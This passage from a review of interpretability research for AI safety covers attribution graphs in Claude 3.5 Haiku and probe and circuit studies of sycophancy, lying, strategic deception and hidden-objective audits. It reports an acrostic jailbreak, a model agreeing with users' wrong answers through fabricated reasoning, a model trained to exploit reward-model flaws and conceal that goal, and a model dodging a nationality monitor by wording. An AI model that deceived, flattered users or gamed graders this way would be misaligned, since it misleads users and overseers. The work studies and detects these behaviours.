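5. They prune the graph by deleting nodes and edges with little influence on the output. This typically removes 90% of the nodes and lowers the share of the behavior explained by 20%. Hundreds of nodes may remain.
6. They label the remaining features by hand, mainly by reading texts on which each one is active, and merge features with similar roles into groups.
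7. They suppress or strengthen these groups in the real model and check whether the other groups and the output change as the graph predicts.

The fourth step is simple because fixing the attention patterns (and the scaling factors that the model applies between layers) makes the direct effects linear:

effect of feature *s* on feature *t* = activation of *s* × weight from *s* to *t*

If two earlier features have activations of 3 and 2, and their weights to *t* are 0.5 and −0.25, they contribute 1.5 and −0.5. Their total contribution is 1.0, and *t* becomes active if the sum of all its inputs exceeds its threshold.

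For example, Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". The graph also connects Dallas directly to Austin, so the model uses a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

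The last step is essential because the graph describes the replacement model, which could reach the same output differently from the original model. But the tests are fairly coarse. The researchers usually change whole groups of features at once and use the range of layers that gives the largest effect. The way the intervention works also guarantees some of the predicted changes in other features. Lindsey and colleagues therefore regard changes in the model's output as the most important evidence.

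The name-copying study gave a faithfulness score, but neither of these papers gives one for its simplified diagrams. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure whether the groups could produce the behavior on their own, because the diagrams leave out necessary but unsurprising parts, such as features that mark a prompt as mathematical.

### Adding 36 and 59

When Haiku completes "36+59=", some features work on the last digits and others on the approximate size of the answer. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a "lookup table" feature for that combination, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. Together, these produce 95.

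The team could check its labels for addition features unusually well because it gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted when each feature was active. A feature that responds to the total produces diagonal lines on this plot, and one that responds to a pair of last digits produces a regular grid of points. For these prompts, the plot completely describes what the feature responds to.

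They then reversed the activation of the "ends in 6" features. This suppressed the whole last-digit path but left the estimate of the sum's size mostly intact, and the model answered 98, as if both numbers ended in 9. Reversing the "ends in 9" features gave 91, although by the same reasoning it should have given 92. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact numbers.

The lookup feature for 6 and 9 is also active in texts that do not look like arithmetic. One is a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to supply the year. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the team replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model's most likely answer changed from 1995 to 1998. The mechanism found on a toy prompt therefore also operates in ordinary text, although the graph does not show how the model detects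 that a reference calls for addition.

These findings agree with the "bag of heuristics" that Nikankin and colleagues found in other models, and also show how the heuristics are connected. When asked how it got 95, Haiku described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, which is not the method it used.

### Refusing to advertise a dangerous mixture

To study refusal, Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which produce a toxic gas when mixed. The model will advertise either product alone but refuses to advertise the combination. The team traced what caused the model to begin its refusal with "I".

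In the graph, features for the two chemicals activate features for the dangers of mixing them. These activate "harmful request" features, then refusal features, then features that promote "I". The refusal features and features that mark the text as a conversation with an assistant partly suppress a separate group of features for warning the user.

The team suppressed three of the groups in turn, at two to three times their normal activation in the negative direction:

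| Suppressed group | Reply |
|---|---|
| Dangers of bleach and ammonia | An advertisement, with a warning later on |
| Harmful request | A public safety notice about the mixture |
| Human and assistant | An immediate warning instead of the standard refusal |

These results separate steps that a single refusal direction cannot distinguish. Without the "harmful request" features, the model still used the information that the mixture is dangerous, but it no longer refused. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the directions found in earlier work may represent harm in general rather than refusal. Zhao and colleagues later found separate directions for harm and refusal.

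The team also made graphs for 200 harmful requests and found several dozen features that consistently influenced refusals. These features fell into several loose groups by meaning, which fits the cone of refusal directions better than a single direction. Features for particular harms, such as blackmail and assassination, fed into more general "harmful request" features. Transcoders trained only on pretraining text contained very few refusal features, so the team suspects that pretraining teaches the model about separate kinds of harm and fine-tuning connects them to refusal.

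They also studied a jailbreak that hides the word "bomb" in the first letters of four other words. Haiku wrote "BOMB", began to give instructions and refused only in the next sentence. According to the graph, each letter had contributed to the output separately, without activating any features for bombs. Those features became active once Haiku had written the word, but features for *making* a bomb became active only after it had written "To make a bomb". Strongly activating one of the bomb-making features straight after "BOMB" made the model refuse at once. Activating general bomb features, even much more strongly, raised the probability of a refusal only to 6%.

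The graph was less reliable in explaining the timing of the refusal. It suggested that features for the start of a new sentence promoted "However", the refusal's first word. When the team suppressed these features and kept attention fixed, the model still refused, but started with "I". When they let attention change as well, the model continued giving the instructions. The features therefore affected the refusal itself by changing attention, an effect that the graph leaves out. Attention played an important part in refusal here, unlike in Cheng and colleagues' steering experiments.

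### Working backwards from the user's answer

In the next case, the model's written reasoning misrepresents how it reached its answer. A user asks Haiku for 5 × cos(23423), rounded down, and says they got 4 by hand. The cosine is about 0.755, so the right answer is 3. Haiku cannot easily calculate this cosine. It writes that the value is about 0.8, multiplies that by 5 and confirms the user's answer of 4.

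Lindsey and colleagues traced the "8" in "0.8", the value the model gave for a cosine. In their graph, the user's suggested answer, 4, and the upcoming multiplication by 5 both feed into features for dividing by 5, which feed into a feature for 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8. The model presented the cosine as a step towards the answer but had worked it out backwards from the answer. The researchers call this motivated reasoning.

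To test this, the team suppressed each of five groups by setting it to −5 times its normal activation. The probability of "8" as the next token fell from 67% to 9% or less every time. In three of the five tests, the most likely token became "4", the user's number.

The team also changed the answer that the user claimed to have found. When the user claimed 1, 2 or 3, Haiku gave the cosine as 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6 respectively, and so agreed with the user each time. Even when the user was right, the model reached the answer through a wrong cosine. As a control, the team replaced the cosine with √0.64, which Haiku can calculate. Its graph contained features for the square root of 64, and the model answered 4 whatever the user had claimed. This comparison is strong evidence for the explanation, and once someone has thought of it, they can run it without access to the model's internals.

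The graph does not show why the model uses the user's answer. That probably depends on attention, and the team could only guess that features related to sycophancy or to using hints are involved. They also chose this example with a clear idea of what they would find, which an investigator of an unfamiliar model would not have.

In a third version, the user offered no answer, and Haiku claimed to have used a calculator, which it did not have. The graph showed no sign of a calculation, so Haiku appeared to be guessing. But Lindsey and colleagues could not rule out a calculation that their method had missed, so the evidence is weaker than in the version with the hint, where the graph shows where the number came from.

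### A goal active in every conversation

For the last case, the team studied a version of Haiku that colleagues had trained to exploit flaws in *reward models*, the automated graders used in training, and to keep quiet about it. The training texts included fictional documents listing these flaws, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a new transcoder with 10 million features on pretraining text and the fictional documents, but on no conversations. One feature represented the graders' flaws as the documents described them. It was active in all 100 short conversations the team tried, regardless of topic. When they removed the conversation format from the same texts, it was active in only 1 of the 100. The team had not expected this. The model had linked the flaws to the role of the assistant in general, not only to situations where it could exploit them.

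They found five related features and tested whether the whole group affected three behaviors:

- After writing a poem, the model often added a verse about the poem itself. Suppressing the group lowered the probability of this from about 48% to 12%.
- After listing law schools, the model told the user to call 911 if they witnessed a crime in 42% of replies, and to vote in 56%. Suppression lowered these figures to 6% and 0%.
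- When asked for the best ingredient in a soup, the model answered "chocolate". Suppression made "vegetables" the most likely answer.

The model's training had directly rewarded adding chocolate, but not the verse or the advice about 911. In the soup graph, the strongest paths to "chocolate" bypassed the features for the graders' flaws and ran through ordinary features, such as those for herbs, that promoted it directly. The training seems to have produced a habit as well as a general strategy, so removing only the representation of the goal might leave part of the behavior in place.

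The case was easier than a real investigation would be, because the researchers already knew the goal and their transcoder had been trained on documents that described it. They also identified the five related features partly by their strong input from the first feature, so that connection in the graphs is not independent evidence. The paper leaves open whether the method could find a subtler goal that no training document spells out.

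### The four cases side by side

The interventions in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* differ much more between cases than the similar-looking diagrams suggest. In the table, −1× means the researchers reversed a group's normal activation, and −10× means they pushed it ten times as far in the negative direction.

| Case | Groups in the diagram | Strength of suppression | Main effect | Left unexplained |
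|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | About 14 | −1× | 95 becomes 98 or 91 | How the model recognizes a sum in ordinary text |
| Refusal | 10 | −2× to −3× | Refusal becomes an advertisement or a warning | How attention affects when a refusal starts |
| False reasoning | 6 | −5× | "8" falls from 67% to 9% or less | Why the model uses the user's answer |
| Hidden goal | 5 to 7 per example | Up to −10× | Verse about the poem falls from 48% to 12% | Whether subtler goals would be visible |

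The number of groups is a poor measure of how complicated a behavior is, because the researchers decide what to merge and what to omit. Addition has the most groups and is the best understood of the four.

All the cases needed manual grouping, because no automated method that Ameisen and colleagues tried covered all the groupings they needed. The labels for addition are the most reliable because the team could check them against plots of all 10,000 sums. Before making those plots, the team thought the lookup feature for 6 and 9 represented any sum ending in 5. Nobody can list every possible harmful request this way, and Ameisen and colleagues expect such mistakes to be worse for refusal, which has dozens of similar features. In the bleach example, the boundaries between "harmful request", "refuse" and "say I" were already fuzzy.

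The researchers also used stronger interventions, perhaps out of necessity, for behaviors further from arithmetic, possibly because the feature groups captured less of the mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues suggest this explanation in another case study, on how Haiku declines questions it cannot answer. In Haiku, "can't answer" features are active by default, and features for familiar people suppress them. Strengthening the "known answer" features made the model name a sport for an invented person, as predicted. But strengthening the "unknown name" features did not make it decline a question about Michael Jordan, even at 20 times their normal activation. The team says such failures were uncommon in its case studies.

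The strengths are not strictly comparable, because the groups contain different features in different layers and the hidden-goal model had its own, smaller transcoder. A fairer measure would be the weakest intervention that works in each case, but the papers do not report it.

Some of these findings are also more general than others. The addition features work across thousands of sums. The team tested rhyme planning on 25 poems, and inserting features for a chosen word made the line end with that word 70% of the time. The detailed refusal graph covers one request, although some of its features recur in other requests. The main feature for the hidden goal was active in every conversation tested, but the team traced its effects in only three.

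### What the graphs miss, and later work

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter. The paper does not break the figure down by type of behavior, so readers cannot tell from it whether the method fails more often on refusal or deception than on arithmetic.

Some of the method's known weaknesses are particularly serious for safety work. Each graph explains one token, and the team had not applied the method to prompts longer than about a hundred tokens. If a model misleads someone over a long conversation, there may be no single token worth tracing. The graphs also show only active features by default, which makes it hard to explain why a model failed to refuse.

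Attention was the most obvious omission. When Haiku answers a multiple-choice question with "B", the original graph traces the answer to the "B" in the prompt but doesn't show why Haiku chose that option. Later in 2025, Anthropic's *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues) explained attention patterns in terms of interactions between pairs of features and added this information to attribution graphs. Anthropic's study of harm pressure used the same kind of analysis.

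Error nodes have been harder to eliminate. Haiku's largest transcoder had a reconstruction error of about 22%, and the errors can dominate when a prompt is unusual. In one test, the model refused a request for malware written in scrambled spelling. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace where the refusal came from. The harm-pressure study, published in November 2025, still found error components that interacted with the "refuse-and-redirect" feature in ways the study could not fully describe. Later work listed in the Transformer Circuits Thread includes a new approach to transcoders, based on mixtures of linear transformations.

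Other work has made the method easier to use. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that generates attribution graphs for popular open models and a website, Neuronpedia, for exploring them. *circuit-tracer*, a library for generating these graphs, also lets users set features to chosen values and observe the output, so outsiders can test graphs as well as draw them. In an overview on Neuronpedia, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath present replications and extensions by researchers from five organizations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI.

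Reading the graphs remained slow. With Anthropic's own interface, a trained researcher could usually get the overall picture in one to two hours, not counting follow-up tests. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* describes a first experiment that took several days of annotating activations by hand, then proposes comparing how the same features respond to related prompts. This could help with labeling, since a feature's role is easier to judge from several controlled contrasts than from one graph.

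For a safety audit, the success rate matters more than the reading time. Lindsey and colleagues think the method might sometimes catch a problem, but they see a significant chance that it would miss the computation that matters. They say that if an auditor traced a model's answers and found nothing wrong, the auditor should only slightly lower their estimate of the probability that the model is dangerous.

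## Sycophancy, lying and deception

A language model can give a false answer for different reasons. Suppose a user says they believe the capital of Australia is Sydney and asks if they are right. A sycophantic model says yes. A model may also name Sydney because someone has told it to lie. In strategic deception, the model uses a falsehood to achieve something, without anyone asking it to lie. For example, it might give wrong answers in a safety test so that its developers release it.

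Researchers have looked for circuits behind sycophancy and instructed lying. They mainly study strategic deception with probes, which are meant to detect it from a model's activations. Even if sycophancy and instructed lying share a circuit, strategic deception may work differently.

### Does the model notice the mistake?

The strongest evidence that circuit methods carry over from toy tasks comes from a study of sycophancy, *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026). It tests whether a model that agrees with a user's mistake has missed the mistake or has detected it and agreed anyway. If the model misses the mistake, developers need to make it better at recognizing false claims, but if it detects the mistake, a monitor could look for that signal inside the model.

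Pandey studied twelve open models from five companies, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, using three tasks:

- For sycophancy, the user gives a right or wrong answer to a trivia question and asks, "Am I correct?"
- For "factual lying", the model judges whether a statement is true or false. The name is misleading, because the model need not say anything false.
- For instructed lying, one prompt tells the model to assert a wrong answer, and a matched prompt tells it to answer truthfully.

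The study ranks attention heads by how much their output changes between the two versions of a task:

importance of a head = length of (average output in one version − average output in the other)

For sycophancy and factual lying, one version contains a wrong answer and the other a right one. Gemma-2-2B has 208 attention heads, and 13 of the top 15 for sycophancy were also in the top 15 for factual lying, compared with about one expected by chance. Across the twelve models, the overlap ranged from 40% to 87%, with a median of 67%. The two tasks used different questions, so shared content cannot explain the overlap. In the seven models tested on instructed lying, the top heads for that task overlapped with those for sycophancy by 25% to 74%.

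The overlap seems to depend on whether the task requires judging correctness. When Pandey replaced the true-or-false task in Gemma-2-2B with another task that required this judgment, 13 of the 15 heads still matched, compared with only 5 for a task that didn't.

However, the sycophancy ranking compares the user's wrong claims with right ones, regardless of how the model replies. A head that responds to the user's error can therefore rank highly even if it does not affect whether the model agrees.

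Pandey used path patching, the technique from the name-copying study, to measure the heads' effects. In Gemma-2-2B, the effects of 275 connections on sycophancy correlated at 0.993 with their effects on factual lying. For the 216 connections common to all three tasks, the correlations were at least 0.973. In Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, the correlations were 0.988 to 0.995. These correlations are much stronger evidence of a shared mechanism than two similar lists of heads.

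The top heads in Gemma-2-2B attended to the same places, mainly punctuation and fixed parts of the prompt, whether the user was right or wrong, but they copied different information from there. Cheng and colleagues found the same for refusal steering, whereas the name-copying circuit works largely by changing where heads attend.

### Silencing the shared heads

Pandey then set the output of the 13 shared heads in Gemma-2-2B to zero. The model agreed with 81% of users' mistakes, up from 28%, while its accuracy on true-or-false questions barely changed (69% to 70%). So the heads reduce agreement with mistaken users, but the model can answer factual questions about as well without them. This is hard to explain if sycophancy is simply a lack of knowledge.

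But the unchanged accuracy is also puzzling. If these heads carry the signal that a statement is false, silencing them should make the model worse at spotting false statements. Gemma may have another way to judge them, or the signal may be closer to "reject this" than to "this is false". The model's vocabulary gives some support to the second explanation, since one end of the shared direction favors words such as "neither" and "none", and the other favors "yup" and "agreed".

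The effect also varies between models. Qwen3-8B agreed with every mistake before the intervention, and silencing its shared heads *reduced* agreement by 61 percentage points. Its accuracy on true-or-false questions was 50% before and after, no better than guessing, so the unchanged score does not show that it kept its factual knowledge.

Pandey also ranked heads more directly, by patching them one at a time in three of the smaller models and measuring the effect on the answer. The top 15 heads for sycophancy and the top 15 for factual lying had 10 in common in Gemma-2-2B and 11 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 3 in Llama-3.1-8B. Three is still more than chance would produce, but much less than the 66% overlap from ranking heads by output.

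To test whether the shared heads are sufficient, Pandey removed all attention heads and restored the shared ones in order of importance. In Gemma-2-2B, two heads were enough to match the full model's rate of sycophancy. In Phi-4, with only one of its 1,600 heads restored, the model agreed with 41% of mistakes, compared with 1% for the full model. Like the refusal circuits found in base models, the Phi-4 circuit exaggerates the full model's behavior.

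### Larger models, further training and opinions

In the largest models, the shared heads no longer seem necessary. Pandey replaced the outputs of all 57 shared heads in Llama-3.1-70B with their averages. Sycophancy rose by only 3.5 points, which was indistinguishable from the effect of replacing random heads. The proposed explanation is that other parts of the model could compensate, since the 57 heads are only about 1% of the model's heads.

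Removing the sycophancy direction from the residual stream worked better, raising sycophancy by 10.5 points in Llama-3.1-70B and 27 points in Llama-3.3-70B. This resembles refusal, which researchers can control through a direction even though they have not found a small set of components that the model needs for it.

The two Llama models started from the same weights, but Meta's later training reduced the rate of sycophancy from 39% to 3.5%. The number of heads shared between the top 72 for sycophancy and the top 72 for factual lying fell only from 57 to 51. Pandey also trained Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B to correct mistaken users. Sycophancy fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral and from 52% to 28% in Gemma, but a probe trained on users' claims still distinguished true from false statements about as well as before. Training may therefore change how a model responds to an error more than whether it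 represents the error. If so, a prompt could still trigger the old sycophantic response.

Agreement about opinions works differently. On contested claims, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, many of the same heads ranked highly in five models. But the opinion direction was almost perpendicular to the one for factual correctness, with cosine similarities below 0.14 in absolute value. Silencing the shared heads had small effects, with opposite signs in different models. Two behaviors can evidently use the same heads without relying on the same information.

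The paper's title also suggests more than its definition of lying supports. Pandey uses "lying" to mean a linear signal that separates true from false statements, and makes no claim about intent. The results support the view that models often register a user's mistake, but not that they agree in order to mislead.

### When a user's opinion takes effect

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, had already looked for the layers at which a user's opinion changes the answer. They gave seven models, each with around 7 billion parameters, multiple-choice exam questions in which the user claimed to believe a wrong option. On average, the models chose that option 63.7% of the time. Claims of expertise made little difference, but the models agreed less when the prompt attributed the belief to someone else.

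The team used the *logit lens* to follow the answer through the layers. This method applies the model's final output matrix to the residual stream after an earlier layer, which shows roughly what the model would answer if it stopped there. In Llama 3.1 8B, prompts with and without the user's opinion gave similar results up to about layer 10. The results began to diverge around layer 16, and the user's option became dominant at about layer 19.

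The team calls this an override of learned knowledge, which suggests that the model first settled on the right answer and then abandoned it. But when the user gave an opinion, the model never formed a strong preference for the right answer in any layer, so the opinion seems to have stopped that preference from forming. This does not contradict Pandey's account, because a model could detect that the user's option is wrong without having identified the right one. The agreement rate also counts every question, including any that the model could not have answered without the user's suggestion.

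The team's patching experiment was a weak causal test. Replacing the activation at layer 32 with its value from the prompt without an opinion substantially reduced sycophancy. But layer 32 is the model's last layer, so the patch largely replaces the answer itself and reveals little about how the model reached it.

Pandey used the logit lens to compare cases in which a model resisted the user's mistake with cases in which it agreed. In Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B, the internal difference between these cases peaked before the last layer and then shrank, which is consistent with late layers partly overriding an earlier judgment. In Llama-3.1-70B, the difference was largest at the last layer, with no sign of a separate override, so a pattern found in small models may not hold in large ones.

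### One behavior or several

Other researchers have concluded that sycophancy and lying have distinct mechanisms, mostly because probes trained on one work poorly on the other. They usually measure a probe by its *AUROC*, the chance that it gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. A perfect ranking gives 1, guessing gives 0.5, and a score below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank negative examples above positive ones.

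*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel et al., 2026) trained probes to separate true and false statements about facts, definitions, logic, fiction and ethics. In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on one kind of truth generally worked on the others. But the probes did little better than chance (AUROC of about 0.55) on sycophantic lies, in which the model had changed its earlier answer to match the user's.

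A probe trained on all the kinds of truth and lies together worked well on each of them, so a general direction exists even though training on a single kind does not find it. But steering along that direction slightly worsened the model's answers, while steering along the more specific directions improved them. The model may therefore make little use of the general direction.

Pandey's sycophancy probes transferred better, reaching AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.85 on true and false statements in three models, though only 0.61 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The proposed explanation for the conflict is that ordinary probes also pick up details specific to their training task, which hide what the tasks share. But the labels also differ, as Pandey's probes are trained to detect whether the *user* is wrong, while Ying and colleagues label whether the *model* gives up its answer. A model could represent the user's error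 much as it represents any false statement and still represent its own decision to give in separately.

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* supports the idea that models register errors. In Qwen3-30B, the directions for agreeing with a true claim and agreeing with a false one were nearly identical in early layers (cosine similarity of about 0.99) but nearly orthogonal by layer 25 (about 0.07). The model therefore distinguished the two kinds of agreement internally, even though both repeat what the user said and can look the same in its output. The direction for flattering the user was separate throughout, and steering along any one of the three directions had little effect on the other two behaviors.

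The separation also depends on the model. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, created conversations in which a user pushes back after the model has corrected a fact or declined to share an opinion. They compared the cases in which the model gave in with those in which it did not:

| Measure | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
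| Factual probe tested on opinions (AUROC) | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Opinion probe tested on facts (AUROC) | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Cosine similarity of steering vectors | 0.84 | −0.11 |

Factual and opinion sycophancy are nearly the same in this Gemma model and largely separate in the Llama model, so Pandey's finding that opinions use a perpendicular direction may not hold for every model or definition. The separation is useful in practice because steering Llama with two vectors reduced its opinion sycophancy to 7%, compared with 14% for one combined vector.

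### Sycophancy features and refusal

If sycophancy is part of the reason a model helps with harmful requests, making the model less sycophantic should also make it refuse more. Wang, Zou and Wu (2026), in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, tested this in three Qwen3.5 base models. They collected 1,400 pairs of sycophantic and independent answers from each model, covering seven kinds of situation, including bad plans, false premises and harmful requests. They then used a sparse autoencoder to find the feature whose activation differed most between the sycophantic and independent answers.

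Steering confirmed that the feature affects behavior. In the smallest model (2 billion parameters), strengthening the feature turned 87.7% of independent answers into sycophantic ones. Suppressing it turned 57.4% of sycophantic answers into independent ones.

The team then used the feature to change what the models learned from fine-tuning on sycophantic answers. During training, they added the feature's direction to each model's activations. This already pushed the model towards sycophancy, so fine-tuning didn't have to change the weights as much to produce sycophantic answers. When the team removed the direction after training, the largest model was 62% less sycophantic than one fine-tuned in the ordinary way.

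But its refusals of harmful requests rose by only 2.1% in relative terms, and in the smallest model refusals fell. Adding random features during training could improve refusal just as much, so the small gains may have been unrelated to sycophancy.

The results were better when the user urged the model to comply. Ordinary fine-tuning on sycophantic answers made the models much less likely to refuse under pressure, and the intervention reversed about 95% of this drop in the largest model. That figure may overstate the typical benefit because it comes from a selected version of the model. Still, sycophancy seems to affect whether a model keeps refusing under pressure more than whether it refuses a plain request.

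One feature may also miss much of what makes a model sycophantic, as the single direction in Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu's study did.

### How researchers train a deception probe

For strategic deception, the usual tool is a linear probe. Researchers train and test one as follows:

1. They collect replies from a model and label each as honest or deceptive.
2. They run the replies through the model and record the residual stream at one layer, often averaging over all the tokens in a reply.
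3. They fit a weight for each number in the activation, so that deceptive replies score high and honest ones score low.
4. They test the probe on other replies, preferably from situations unlike those in the training data.

The most common version is logistic regression, which calculates

probability of deception = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Here h is the activation, w is the list of learned weights and b is a constant. The probability is 0.88 when w · h + b equals 2 and 0.12 when it equals −2. A probe takes little compute to run and doesn't change the model. But it can detect any difference between the two sets of replies, including tone or topic, and it doesn't show whether the model uses that information.

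In an early study, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) reports that the probe reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on examples of strategic deception outside its training data.

Other probes have transferred less well. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe for Llama-3.1-8B on role-played deception and tested it on three other datasets. Two come from a scenario in which a model acts as a trading agent and may lie about using inside information, and the third involves deliberate underperformance. The probe's AUROCs were 0.706 and 0.874 on insider trading and 0.606 on underperformance. Probes trained directly on these datasets reached 0.869 to 0.950, so the activations contained information that the probe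 trained on role-play missed.

They improved the probe by restricting it to a few *principal components*, the directions along which the training activations vary most. A language model read examples from both ends of each direction and rated how likely the contrast between them was to apply elsewhere. Using only the 19 best-rated directions raised the weaker insider-trading score from 0.706 to 0.881, but raised the underperformance score only from 0.606 to 0.662. Interpreting the directions therefore helped to find a more general signal, though it helped least on the dataset that differed most from the training data.

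### Results on Liars' Bench

Liars' Bench, introduced by Kretschmar and colleagues in 2025, tests lie detectors on several kinds of lie. It varies the model's reason for lying and what the lie is about. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested seven types of probe on four of its datasets. Their training data included fabrications, omissions and exaggerations from another collection. These are the AUROCs of the logistic probe in Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, measured about 20% and 66% of the way through the layers:

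| Kind of lie | Early layer | Later layer | Trained on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting itself, such as claiming to be human | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Choosing a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.75 to 0.82 |
| Denying that it has hazardous knowledge | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.94 to 0.95 |

The last column gives results for probes trained on half of each dataset and tested on the other half. Their task was also easier because they read activations after a follow-up question about whether the reply was deceptive. The results still show that the models' activations usually contained enough information to separate lies from honest answers within one dataset.

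Neither more complex probes nor features from a sparse autoencoder consistently improved results. Training on all three kinds of lie together was not the best choice for any dataset. Moustafa and colleagues conclude that a single detector for all lies is unlikely to work and suggest combining specialized ones, which would require knowing in advance which kinds of lie to prepare for.

The most striking result is the score of 0.13 on denials of hazardous knowledge. A probe with no useful information should score about 0.5, so a score of 0.13 means the probe separated lies from honest answers fairly well but ranked them the wrong way round. In the original benchmark, another probe had a similar score, 0.12, on Llama 3.3 70B.

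*Rift* (2026) reports much better transfer, with a deception probe that works across model families and different ways of prompting a lie. A version trained only on lies in English detected lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German perfectly. Translation changes the words of a lie but not its purpose, so a probe that transfers across languages could still fail on a different kind of lie.

### Why a truth probe can give reversed results

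Jayabahu shows that the choice of training examples can produce a score far below 0.5, which might otherwise suggest that a model has learned to hide the truth from the probe. In the experiment, the prompt gives the model a secret value of 0 or 1. The model should report it truthfully to an ally and give the opposite value to a rival.

Suppose a researcher trains a probe only on conversations with allies. In these, the true value and the answer the model should give are always the same, so the training data cannot show which of the two the probe has learned. With rivals, the two are always opposite. If the probe has learned the expected answer, it will then rank the true values backwards. For any such probe,

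AUROC for the truth + AUROC for the expected answer = 1

Jayabahu rewarded Gemma-2-9B for deceiving rivals until it did so every time. A probe trained on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth when tested on conversations with rivals, and therefore 0.994 for the expected answer. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 for the truth on the same test activations, so the model had not erased the true value.

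The demonstration is simpler than real deception, because the secret appears in the prompt and the probe may be reading a copy of it. The better probe also had about twice as many training examples, including labeled lies. Jayabahu does not claim that the same problem explains failures in other studies. Moustafa and colleagues suspect that their scores were reversed partly because their training conversations differed from the benchmark. In either case, a low score alone is poor evidence that a model is concealing what it knows.

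### The lack of confirmed examples

All these tests depend on correct labels. But as Smith and colleagues argue, no one can yet label examples of strategic deception with confidence, because the same behavior can often have a simpler cause.

In one example, a model learned to summarize loan applications while favoring certain nationalities. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality, so the model described applicants from disfavored groups in more critical language. The model may have planned to fool the monitor, or training may have given it a habit of writing more harshly about some people. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to see how the model's behavior changes when its apparent beliefs about the monitor change.

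Role-play causes a similar problem. In one test, Gemini 2.5 Pro played a secret service agent who lies to the president about a security breach. Its reply described the agent's rigid posture and calm expression, as a short story would. When researchers asked who would write prompts like those in the benchmark, Gemini often guessed an AI safety researcher. The insider-trading scenario used to test deception probes also gives the model a character to play, so a probe that works there may detect acting rather than deception.

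Some of the labels in Liars' Bench are open to the same objection. In an early version of the hazardous-question test, Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so deliberately to disrupt the user's plan. A model trying to deceive the user would be unlikely to announce it. Anthropic's circuit study of harm pressure in Claude 3.5 Haiku suggests another explanation, that refusal interferes with choosing the right letter. A benchmark would count all of these wrong answers as lies, although they have different causes.

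Smith and colleagues consider several ways around the problem. Researchers could look for statements that the model believes to be false, which are easier to produce than strategic deception, but they would still have to establish what the model believes. They could use cases in which the model writes down a plan to deceive, but a probe trained on those might recognize only the written plan and fail on a model that deceives without writing one. Studying real actions, such as those of a coding agent, gives better evidence of what a model is trying to do but leaves more explanations to rule out.

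Circuit researchers face the same difficulty. If a prompt meant to produce deception triggers role-play instead, they may find a circuit for role-play, and a high faithfulness score would not reveal the mistake.

Different cases of deception may also have no common mechanism. Smith and colleagues compare deception to a tactic in chess. A program that searches through possible moves may often use a tactic that no part of the program represents, because the search arrives at it separately each time. If models deceive in a similar way, there might be no direction for a probe to read and no compact circuit that covers all cases.

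Researchers can also train a false belief or a hidden goal into a model, so that they know what it should be concealing and can tell whether an investigation has found it. They still have to check the model's behavior to see whether it has adopted the belief or goal.

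## Finding hidden objectives in auditing exercises

Researchers test whether an investigation can uncover a hidden objective by training one into a model and asking colleagues who don't know the objective to find it. In this work, an *objective* is a goal that a model pursues consistently across many settings, including ones not seen in training. It is hidden if the model generally does not disclose it when asked. An *alignment audit* is an investigation of whether a model has undesired objectives or behaviors, and an *auditing game* is a practice audit in which the organizers know the answer.

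An auditing game tests whether interpretability helps people find a problem that nobody has described to them, whereas a faithfulness score measures how well a circuit reproduces a known behavior.

### A model that exploits its graders

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with the hidden goal of exploiting reward models. Lindsey and colleagues traced the same goal with attribution graphs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common stage of training, a reward model imitates human judgments to score the language model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the reward model makes systematic errors, the language model may learn to exploit them in ways that harm users.

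The team invented 52 such errors, which they call biases. Besides preferring chocolate in recipes, the fictional reward models mark down answers that recommend seeing a doctor. The training had two main stages:

1. A language model wrote fictional news articles, paper abstracts, company memos and other documents about the biases, many of them citing an invented Oxford study. The team continued Haiku's training on these texts. This taught the model about the biases but did not yet make it exploit them.
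2. The team trained the model to exploit 47 of the 52 biases. It first imitated example answers and then went through reinforcement learning with a simulated reward model that had those 47 biases.

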